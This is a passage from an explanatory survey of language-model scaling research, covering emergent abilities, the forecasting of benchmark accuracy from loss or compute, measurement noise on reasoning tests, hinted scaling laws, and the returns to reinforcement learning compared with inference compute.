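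They then examined the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench. More than 92% appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the output exactly matches the target, and the other only if the model gives the right option the highest probability. The second rule can hide progress even when answers are short, since a model that raises its probability for the right one of two options from 10% to 49% still gets no credit. When they scored Google's LaMDA models with the *Brier score* instead, the jumps disappeared. This score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct values, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others.

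The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes a numerical test for detecting jumps in scores. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% at four increasing model sizes fall below the test's threshold, though most people would call that a jump. The survey also lists tasks, such as modular arithmetic, that stay discontinuous under other scoring rules.

The formula limits how much the scoring rule can explain. For accuracy to rise from 10% to 80%, the loss on the answer's tokens must fall about tenfold, however long the answer is. At the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154, that would take about four million times as much compute. If accuracy on a task rises this much within a tenfold increase in compute, the loss on its answers must fall roughly in inverse proportion to compute, far faster than the loss on text in general. So the scoring rule can account for a long flat stretch and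 a gradual S-shape, but an abrupt rise also requires the model to learn something quickly.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted benchmark performance against loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. On eight, performance improved steadily as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a collection of Chinese exams, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On these, models of every size did no better than guessing and began to improve only when their loss fell to about 2.2. This threshold is specific to the experiment, because loss depends on the text and on how the tokenizer divides it.

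Du and colleagues still found the threshold on both sets of exams when they measured the probability of the right option or the Brier score. They also explained that a model can improve its Brier score, where lower is better, just by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the answers. A model that puts all its probability on one of four options at random has an expected score of 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% has a score of 0.75. The smooth curves for LaMDA are therefore weaker evidence of smooth learning than they seem.

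Chance may also produce some of the jumps. Training starts from random parameters and presents the data in a random order, but researchers usually train only one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds and tested whether they could add numbers longer than any in their training data. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had mostly learned the method and one that hadn't. The share of successful models and the average accuracy grew gradually with size, but the most common result jumped. Someone who trained a single model at each size would probably see a jump too.

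The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy. They found a similar split in a Qwen model with 500 million parameters. They reset its top layer and trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, using 80 random seeds. One group scored near 0% and the other at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The lower group had failed to learn the multiple-choice format, so this experiment tests learning of the format more than knowledge. Repeating full training runs of large models this often would cost too much, so nobody knows how much of the emergence in large models comes from chance.

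A flat score is weak evidence that larger models will also fail, and this is the part of the original claim that still holds. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed that models often improve steadily while the score stays flat, but later experiments refute the stronger claim that every jump disappears under a continuous scoring rule. The jump in a single training run can be real even when the chance of success changes gradually.

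### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced how a loss becomes a multiple-choice score. A model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary. The evaluator keeps only the probabilities of the listed options, rescales them to sum to 100%, and gives a point if the right option has the highest probability.

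Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 2% and the best wrong option 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The loss on the right answer falls from 3.9 to 3.2, but the score on this question drops from one to zero.

One study measured how closely performance on each question followed compute, in five families of models on popular multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, the correlation between compute and the log probability of the right answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one across the listed options reduced that share to about 40%, and scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. Using the Brier score instead didn't restore it. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires predicting how the probabilities of the wrong options will change, which can't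 be determined from the loss on the right answer.

### Forecasting accuracy in two steps or one

The usual forecast of a benchmark score has two steps. The forecaster fits a power law from compute to loss, and then an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy, such as

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

where L is the loss, b is the level of guessing, a is the height of the rise, L₀ is the loss at its midpoint and k is its steepness.

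Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left out the loss and fitted accuracy, Q, directly to compute, C:

−ln Q = A / C^α

This is the formula from the 20-token example, with a power law for the loss. When Q is close to one, −ln Q almost equals the error rate, so near the top of a benchmark the formula becomes the classical power law for error. For multiple-choice tests, accuracy was first rescaled so that guessing counts as zero.

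They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and, for the main test, used 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6×10^21 FLOP and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error on 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, while two-step forecasts had an average error of 4.4 or 4.7 points, depending on the curve used in the second step.

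Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger errors to the second step, which can amplify a mistake in the predicted loss. In the 20-token example, predicting a loss of 0.06 when the true value is 0.05 lowers the predicted accuracy from 37% to 30%.

The fit excludes runs that scored less than five points above guessing, because those results were too noisy. The formula therefore can't predict when models will start to score above chance on a task, which is what the emergence dispute was about, and it is of little help on benchmarks where small models score near zero. It also assumes that unlimited compute would bring perfect accuracy, although another version has a lower ceiling for benchmarks with mislabelled questions. For models trained on ordinary web text instead of a mixture with code and mathematics, the formula still fitted eight benchmarks well, but scores on code and mathematics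 stayed at chance.

### Why the forecasts seem to disagree

A few months earlier, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) had reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the others, as the loss fell, performance got worse, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend, or was too noisy to extrapolate.

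Some of these patterns depended on how they were measured. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web corpora, RedPajama and C4, on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. At a given loss, the RedPajama models did better when the loss was measured on C4's text, but the C4 models did better when it was measured on program code. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, where three of them followed a different trend. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one study and improved cleanly in the other, which offered more answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study, but only because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

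In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast a language model's accuracy instead of using a formula. The network takes the probabilities that the language model gives to 256,000 individual tokens and the model's accuracies during the first 20% of a training run, and predicts the model's accuracy later in the run. On 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve that predicts accuracy from average loss, even though they gave the curve the true future loss.

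Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that averaging the loss throws away useful information, since two models can have the same average loss but high losses on different tokens. That is probably true, but most of the improvement seems to come from the past accuracies. On nine of the ten benchmarks for which they list errors, a version of the network that received past accuracies but no token probabilities achieved more than half of the improvement. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a description, the S-shaped curve was off by 4.0 points, this version by 0.9 and the full network by 0.5. Early results from a run are very informative, but a developer doesn't have them when deciding whether to start it.

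All these forecasts are for models straight after pretraining, but developers train nearly every model further before releasing it, for example to follow instructions. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the accuracy that models can reach after this *post-training*, given the amount of compute used in pretraining. They gathered results for about 7,000 models and, for each of six benchmarks, fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of models should fall below at any level of compute. At 10^24 FLOP, the curves give accuracies of 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard competition mathematics and 42% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

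On four of the six benchmarks, a curve fitted to one period's models also described the next period's, and the share of models below it stayed within two points of 98%. In mathematics, the score attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute kept rising. If a plot of mathematics scores against pretraining compute combined older small models with newer large ones, some of the progress in training methods would therefore look like returns to compute.

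Zhang and colleagues also found that base models, before any post-training, often scored lower than others trained with less compute. The attainable score after post-training rose much more consistently with compute. Base models were already close to that score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but far below it in mathematics and instruction following. The curve of attainable scores describes roughly the best 2% of public attempts, so a typical developer should expect a lower score, and a new method could exceed it.

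| Study | What differs between models | Basis of the forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | Compute, with a fixed recipe and data | Compute | Average error of 2.0 points on 12 benchmarks |
| Lourie and colleagues | Size, amount of text and source of text | Loss | Reliable trend on 18 of 46 tasks |
| Hu and colleagues | Size, data, random seed and model family | Token probabilities and early accuracies | Average error of 1.99 points on 66 tasks |
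| Zhang and colleagues | Almost everything, including post-training | Pretraining compute | Attainable score stable on 4 of 6 benchmarks |

Differences in these conditions explain most of the conflict. Krajewski and colleagues changed little besides compute, extrapolated less than tenfold, and chose popular benchmarks on which their models had already risen above chance. Lourie and colleagues used a wider range of tasks and models trained on several corpora. They also counted a task as predictable only if performance followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so a clean S-shape, which the direct formula can fit, counted as a failure. The figure of 39% therefore applies to one collection of tasks and one standard of success, and is not the share of all abilities that improve predictably. There is also little reason to expect two-point errors when comparing models from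 different companies, since Hu and colleagues' S-shaped curve had about four times as much error on unfamiliar model families as on new random seeds of familiar models.

### When equal loss means equal capability

In Du and colleagues' experiments, models with the same loss had nearly the same scores whatever their size, but they had all trained on the same data. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) tested which parts of the setup matter, using more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved states of a model during training). The researchers plotted each checkpoint's loss on general text against its loss on the right answers to benchmark questions. Changing the model's size, context length or optimiser settings left the checkpoints on the same curve, and changing the tokenizer or architecture moved them only slightly. Changing the pretraining data moved them to a clearly different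 curve.

Four of their models, each with about 420 million parameters, illustrate this. Llama is a transformer, while Mamba has a quite different architecture. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages.

| Model | Training data | Loss on general text | Loss on benchmark answers | Loss on MMLU answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
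| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |

The two Llama models predict general text equally well on average, but the one trained on educational pages is far better at predicting the answers to exam questions. On HellaSwag, the model trained on C4 is slightly better. Loss is thus a good way to compare models only when they share their training data.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) calls the link between loss and ability under fixed data the *perplexity-capability correspondence*, and points out that it holds even for abilities that are hard to predict. In Du and colleagues' setup, two models with a loss of 2.1 would have about the same exam score, but nobody could have predicted that score from models with a loss of 2.5, which all scored at chance.

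Their own experiments suggest that trends among small models can look irregular simply because too few training settings were tried. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each model size, they could see no scaling law even for the loss, but with 256 combinations they got an accurate one. Small models were the most sensitive to these settings.

The correspondence has exceptions even when the data are the same. Mayilvahanan and colleagues noticed that some public models deviated from the expected curve, perhaps because they used the same parameters to read tokens and to predict them. They also cite Saunshi and colleagues, who found that adding layers gradually during training changed how perplexity translated into accuracy. Models with equal loss on the right answers can also differ in accuracy, because accuracy depends on the probabilities they assign to the wrong options too.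 On ARC-Challenge, one of Mayilvahanan and colleagues' Mamba models never beat chance, although its loss on the right answers fell smoothly.

Tay and colleagues, whose work Du and colleagues review, found that models with different architectures but the same pretraining loss could perform differently after fine-tuning on a task. Comparing pretraining losses is therefore most informative about models before post-training, but users nearly always use them afterward.

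## Why scaling is hard to measure on reasoning tasks

Post-training can greatly change a model's score on problems that take many steps to solve, such as those in competition mathematics and programming. It is hard to measure how good a single model is on these problems, and harder to measure how quickly scores rise with compute.

### Floors, noise and leaked questions

Small models solve almost none of the harder problems, so their scores give a forecaster no trend to extend. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted a standard S-shaped curve to the scores of two small Qwen2.5 models on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Both models scored near zero. The curve predicted almost 100% for the family's 32-billion-parameter model, but the model actually scored 12%. The forecast was close to arbitrary because a steep curve and a nearly flat one fit two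 scores near zero equally well. Krajewski and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving such models out of their fits, but a forecaster who does that must first train larger models.

Reasoning tests are also small. A year's AIME has 30 problems, and if a model solves half of them, the standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 9.1 percentage points

A score of 50% is therefore compatible with a true accuracy between about 32% and 68%. Reducing the standard error to one percentage point would take 2,500 problems.

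Researchers often let the model attempt each problem several times and average the results. With n problems and k attempts at each, the squared standard error is

(variance of p across problems) / n + (average of p(1 − p)) / (nk)

where p is the model's chance of solving a particular problem. If that chance is 50% on all 30 problems, 16 attempts at each reduce the standard error from 9.1 points to 2.3. If the model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, extra attempts make no difference, because all the uncertainty comes from which problems the examiners happened to set. Two models that take the same test share some of this luck, so the gap between them is usually more reliable than either score.

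Repeating long tasks is expensive. Van Adrichem and colleagues calculate that a frontier model's single attempt at a hacking exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute costs roughly $3,000 to $5,000.

Test questions also leak into training data, because people post and discuss them online. Suppose a model can solve 40% of the problems on a test but has memorised the answers to a random fifth of them. It will score 52%. If a smaller model trained on the same web pages can also solve 40% but has memorised none of the answers, the larger model's 12-point advantage looks like a return to scale. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) acknowledges in a footnote that the group's own earlier figures on inference prices were probably unusually vulnerable to such leaks. A newly written exam helps, but only for models whose training data predates the exam.

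A score also depends on how the evaluator runs the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer by default, and a lower limit could have cut off some longer solutions. They also set the *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Post-training can also affect scores differently in different models. When they trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell.

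Even the ranking of models can depend on the number of attempts. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven weak models on questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard expert questions, both by average accuracy and by the share of questions solved at least once in k attempts. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for agreement no better than chance. τ was 0.62 with five attempts and 0.05 with fifty.

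### Hinted scaling laws

To get around the floor, van Adrichem and colleagues make a test easier in small steps by giving the model hints. The *hint level*, H, is zero for the original test and rises as the model gets more help. They try three kinds of hint.

| Hint | Help the model gets | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The first part of a worked solution, up to a fraction H of its length | A worked solution |
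| Masking | The whole solution, with a random share 1 − H of the words blanked out | A worked solution |
| Logit mixing | A stronger "teacher" model influences the choice of every token, with a weight of H | A teacher that divides text into the same tokens |

The main experiment used Delphi, an open series of models trained with one recipe at 12 compute budgets from 3×10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. The models have 447 million to 25 billion parameters. On the original GSM8K problems, every model below 10^22 FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2%. When the models were given a solution with half its words masked, every model from 9×10^18 FLOP upwards scored above 7%. Accuracy rose smoothly as the hints revealed more of the solution, and larger models generally stayed ahead of smaller ones.

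More help and more scale had similar effects, so a single formula could describe both:

accuracy = max( F, L + (A − L) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃) )

Here C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve. L and A are its lower and upper limits, and F is the floor for weak models. The ratio β₂/β₁ is the number of tenfold increases in compute that one unit of hint replaces.

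As a hypothetical example of how this helps with forecasting, suppose there is no floor, the limits are 0 and 100%, each tenfold increase in compute adds 2 to the term inside σ, and a full hint adds 6.

| Training compute (FLOP) | No hint | Half hint | Full hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 10^20 | 0.09% | 1.8% | 27% |
| 10^21 | 0.7% | 12% | 73% |
| 10^23 | 27% | 88% | 99% |

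A forecaster who has only the two smallest models would need an enormous number of attempts to learn anything from the first column. But the last column shows the effect of a tenfold increase in compute, and the 10^20 row shows the effect of a hint. Together they imply that a full hint helps as much as a thousandfold increase in compute, so the unhinted model at 10^23 FLOP should score the same 27% as the fully hinted one at 10^20.

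Using logit mixing, van Adrichem and colleagues fitted the formula to Delphi models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP and forecast the accuracy of the 10^23 FLOP model on the original GSM8K problems. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true accuracy, 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the same models' unhinted scores gave a forecast 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models up to 10^22 FLOP.

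They also tested truncation and masking on Delphi, and on four families of post-trained models using AIME and HLE. The average of the two methods' forecasts beat the standard curve in 17 of 19 comparisons. For the Qwen2.5 models that produced the forecast of almost 100%, the hinted forecast was off by 3 points. Across all model families and tests, hinting cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

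The 3-point forecast needed a good teacher, a Llama model that had the full solution in its prompt. When the researchers instead used a teacher from within each post-trained family, the forecasts were poor. They also had to train several copies of most Delphi models from different random seeds. With only the original copy at each budget, the mean error of the logit-mixing forecasts rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

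Truncation and masking don't need a teacher, but they help only to the extent that the model can use the text it is given. Delphi models below 10^22 FLOP scored at most 12% under truncation even when they saw the whole solution. For models far from the fitted ones, masking forecasts were too low and truncation forecasts were too high, so the average of the two did well partly because their errors cancelled.

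The main comparison also left out cases where every model scored above zero, which would have given a standard curve usable data. Delphi was the only true scaling series, since models in a post-trained family may differ in more than size. The improvement from 21 to 4.3 is therefore good evidence that hints help with forecasting when scores are near zero, but weaker evidence of how accurate such forecasts will be for a new frontier model.

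Hints can also reduce the number of attempts needed when an evaluator only wants to rank weak models. With a truncated solution as a hint, one attempt per problem ranked seven nearly identical models about as well as five or six attempts without hints.

### Scoring each step of a solution

Another way to measure models that rarely reach the right answer is to check how well they predict each step toward it. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on solutions written by stronger or similar models, without having the 18 generate any text. At each token they recorded ten statistics, such as how uncertain the model was and whether the solution's next token was among its five most likely predictions. They averaged each statistic in eight ways, some of which gave more weight to rare words or to points where the model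 was uncertain, producing 80 measures per model.

They then learned a combination of these measures from four reasoning tests and used it to rank the models on two others. The rank correlation with the models' real scores averaged 0.81, where 1 means the same order. The correlation was only 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text and 0.54 for the best single measure chosen in the same way. The method predicts only the models' order, not their accuracy, and it needs real scores on related tests. Some of the ranked models had also helped to fit the combination, so the experiment is a better test of whether the method works on new tasks than of whether it works on new models.

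Patel and colleagues also report that their measures roughly halved the error when forecasting from early in a training run to a point with 18 times as much compute. Ranking 25 collections of training text with these measures took about 1/10,000 as much compute as direct testing.

Simple loss on expert solutions did much worse when van Adrichem and colleagues used it to rank nearly identical models, with a τ of 0.33 on AIME and slightly below zero on HLE. Their models differed by less than a percentage point on AIME, while Patel and colleagues' models ranged from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, so they were much easier to tell apart.

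### Three ways to spend compute

Even with better measurement, it is still unclear whether pretraining, *reinforcement learning* (RL) or inference compute raised a score. In RL, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can usually check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Inference compute grows when a model writes longer reasoning or makes more attempts. Meta tracks how its Muse Spark model scales with all three, according to Help Net Security's *Meta’s Muse Spark takes AI a step closer to personal superintelligence*.

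*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that, for a given amount of reinforcement learning (RL) compute, models with a lower pretraining loss score higher after RL. Pretraining loss correlates less closely with scores measured before RL, so testing models before RL can understate the benefit of better pretraining.

OpenAI's 2024 announcement of o1 included two charts of accuracy on AIME, one against RL compute and one against inference compute. Both have a logarithmic compute axis and show logarithmic returns. On the inference chart, a hundredfold increase in compute raises accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. If the first measurement used one unit of compute, the next nine units added 30 points and the 90 after that added another 30, so the average gain per unit fell tenfold.

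### What repeated attempts buy

Repeated attempts are the simplest use of inference compute, and their returns can be worked out exactly. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails N times in a row with probability (1 − p)^N. The share of problems solved at least once, called Pass@N, is therefore

Pass@N = average over problems of 1 − (1 − p)^N

The chance of failure falls exponentially on any single problem, but it can fall much more slowly across a whole test because the easy problems are solved early, leaving mostly hard ones.

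| Attempts | Failure on one problem with p = 10% | Failure on a test with p spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Failure on a test with more hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 35% | 9.1% | 27% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 0.1% | 2.8% |

After N attempts, the model has probably solved the problems whose chance of success on a single attempt, p, is above 1/N. If the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), then the share with p below 1/N is proportional to N^(−b), so the failure rate follows a power law with exponent b. The exponent is 1 in the third column and 1/2 in the fourth. Schaeffer and colleagues used this argument in 2025 to explain power laws that others had measured for repeated sampling. The same argument applies to Hutter's memorising learner, with rare situations in place of hard problems.

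The failure rate follows a power law in the number of attempts only as long as there are harder problems left to solve. If the model has a 1% chance of solving the hardest problem on each attempt, the failure rate falls exponentially after a few hundred attempts. If the model can't solve some problems at all, the failure rate levels off at those problems' share of the test.

Cheng and colleagues prove that Pass@N, the share of problems solved within N attempts, depends mainly on problems with a success rate around 1/N when N is large. A single attempt almost never solves these problems, so RL can appear to help or hurt depending on the number of attempts. In most of their comparisons, especially in mathematics, RL raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt but lowered the share solved within 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task where the original Qwen model rarely succeeded,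 RL raised both, from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024.

Their explanation is that RL makes a model use some of its existing strategies more often and others less often. Across 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. These strategies weren't necessarily new, because a strategy that the original model uses 5% of the time would be absent from 44% of such sets of 16 answers.

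Lucky guesses also complicate measurement. Random guessing has about a 64% chance of getting a given AIME problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues showing that comparisons can change when graders check the reasoning as well as the final answer.

Pass@N also assumes that something can recognise the right answer among the N attempts. A proof checker or a set of software tests can often do this, but a user with an ordinary question usually can't.

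For tasks with open-ended scores, *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) proposes a yardstick based on Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A 400-point advantage means winning odds of ten to one. Suppose one side keeps the best of ten attempts and the other makes a single attempt with the same model. Each of the 11 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the odds are exactly ten to one. Keeping the best of several independent attempts therefore gains 400 points for each tenfold increase in compute, whatever the task. A system that gains less than this would do better by restarting several times and keeping the best result.

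### Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning

RL training is a one-time cost, while longer reasoning adds to the cost of every use of the model, so developers need to know how the two compare. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) estimates how much of one is equivalent to the other, using OpenAI's charts. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, but Ord judged that each axis spans about a hundredfold increase. A chart from the launch of OpenAI's next model, o3, covers a wider range on another version of AIME.

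| Compute that grows | Increase | Accuracy | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, o1 | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| RL, o1 | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| RL, o1 to o3 | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

A tenfold increase in RL compute adds about half as many points as a tenfold increase in inference compute. Matching the gain from 10 times the inference compute therefore takes about 100 times the RL compute, and matching the gain from 100 times takes about 10,000 times. The o1 inference line is still about twice as steep as the RL line when scores are measured in log-odds, which stretch the scale near 0 and 100%.

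Ord checked the estimate against later models. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, as the exchange rate predicts. Comparing o3 with GPT-5 also gave a factor of about three, but Ord had no independent figure for the increase in RL compute and inferred that it was tenfold from the pattern. Both comparisons assume that nothing else important changed between the models.

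Ord cites estimates that a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, roughly the step between successive GPT generations, improves performance as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Given the relationship above between RL and inference compute, the same gain would need a millionfold increase in RL compute.

RL was still worth scaling at first because developers used so little of it that large increases barely raised total training compute. Suppose RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining. Multiplying it by ten raises total training compute by only 9%. The next tenfold increase, which brings RL level with pretraining, raises the total by 82%, and the one after that multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded in October 2025 that perhaps one more tenfold increase was possible without a very large rise in total compute, and that most later gains would have to come from longer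 reasoning.

Epoch AI agreed that more inference is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already solve, but found the evidence on RL thin. The slopes come from a few points on charts with unlabelled axes, and better methods could make them steeper. Ord's factor depends exponentially on the slope, so if a better method doubled the points gained per tenfold increase in compute, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to a hundredfold one.

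On some tasks, the gains from RL can't be expressed as an equivalent increase in inference compute, because, as Epoch AI points out, RL lets models do things that no amount of inference compute could achieve before. In the LessWrong discussion of *How Well Does RL Scale?*, one reader similarly argued that RL's main benefit is to raise the level at which more inference stops helping. Ord accepted that RL makes longer reasoning useful and regards this as its largest contribution, but stressed that users still have to pay for the extra tokens.

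Ord linked the poor returns to how little a model learns from each RL attempt, which may be thousands of tokens long but is graded only once. Another reader objected that if RL were less efficient than pretraining by a constant factor, its curve would shift to the right without becoming less steep. The slope falls only if the inefficiency grows during training.

Longer answers could make scores rise more slowly with RL compute. Answers from DeepSeek's R1 model grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 during RL. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows as the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. A score that rises with the logarithm of the number of steps then has half the slope when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Ord thought this might explain much of the effect. The reader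 guessed that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold increase in RL, instead of a millionfold one.

The cost of inference also falls quickly. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models that each reached roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 this took about 43 million output tokens, but in December 2025 it took about 5 million. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. The returns are still logarithmic at any given time, but an expensive level of performance may become cheaper.

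Developers can also train a new model on an older model's successful reasoning, as a reader named Peter noted in a reply to Ord's essay. The older model's inference compute then contributes to the new model's training, and the exchange rate doesn't account for this.

Ord's figure is best read as an estimate of how OpenAI's early reasoning models scaled on competition mathematics. The data are consistent enough to support the claim that RL had weak returns in that setting, but not a general scaling law for RL.

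### Reinforcement learning curves with a ceiling

Published experiments with labelled axes allow a closer look. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how the share of mathematics problems that a model solves depends on RL compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

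R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For ScaleRL, the paper's preferred recipe, one fit gave a B of about 2. At that value, the model has made 10% of its possible gain at a third of C_mid, 90% at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times. Each additional GPU-hour adds more than the last until the model has made a quarter of its possible gain, and less after that.

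Well above C_mid, the distance to the ceiling shrinks as C^(−B). An exponent of 2 is far larger than the 0.154 for Chinchilla's reducible loss, but the two curves approach very different limits. Each of Khatri and colleagues' curves describes one model trained repeatedly on the same set of problems, and its ceiling can be low. In one comparison, the best recipe levelled off at solving 61% of held-out problems. Similarly, the error of a classical learner with a fixed class of rules approaches its floor quickly but can't fall below it.

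Several changes raised the ceiling. In an early version of the recipe, it rose from 52% to 61% when the model's final output was calculated with higher numerical precision. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and passed the final score of an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. Allowing 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher final score, and larger batches had a similar effect. A developer who compared only short runs would therefore have chosen the lower token limit and the smaller batches. With small batches, scores on other tests also stopped improving while scores on held-out problems like those used in training kept rising, so a developer who checked only the held-out problems could have missed the lack of improvement elsewhere.

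In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the results up to 100,000. A run with a larger model matched its forecast from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. These forecasts cover only a doubling and a near tripling of compute, whereas Ord's argument concerns increases of 100 to 1,000,000 times.

Over a short range, an S-curve is hard to distinguish from a logarithmic one. Cheng and colleagues fitted both to the first 200 steps of two RL runs, and both usually matched the data almost perfectly. They then continued the runs to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the logarithmic curve, while the run that also included programming problems levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were more reliable for mathematics than for programming and planning. They also derive both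 formulas as local approximations to one simple model of how RL selects strategies, which would explain why each works for a while.

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues studied Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. According to Cheng and colleagues, Tan's team also found scaling laws that could be extrapolated, but tested them only on problems like those used in training.

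The steep S-curves and Ord's slow logarithmic line may be compatible. OpenAI could have improved its recipe, added new problems and allowed longer answers as its RL compute grew. Each change would start a new S-curve with a higher ceiling, and a line through many such curves could rise slowly for a long time. In that case, the slope would depend as much on how quickly researchers raise the ceiling as on compute. The public data isn't enough to confirm this explanation.

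### What developers have disclosed

Frontier developers publish far less about RL than they once did about pretraining. Khatri and colleagues cite 100,000 GPU-hours of RL for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that RL had used about as much compute as pretraining, but the chart had no numbers. Ord guessed a few months later that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had nearly reached that level.

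Meta reported in April 2026 that Muse Spark's scores rose with the logarithm of the number of RL steps. According to Cheng and colleagues, these were scores on training problems, which may rise even when the model gets no better at new ones.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord takes a less one-sided view than before and expects developers to settle on a mixture of pretraining, RL and inference once the easy gains from RL have run out.

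For the newest models, outsiders can usually vary the inference budget, but they can't separate the effects of pretraining and RL. Separating them would require saved versions of one model from different stages of RL, all tested with the same number of tokens. The companies that trained the models have these versions but generally keep the results confidential.

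## Task length and capability indices as measures of progress

Most reasoning benchmarks score one answer to one problem, so a model that already gets 99% right can improve its score only slightly. But much of the work people pay for takes hundreds of consecutive steps, and raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes a large difference in that work.

### How small gains compound

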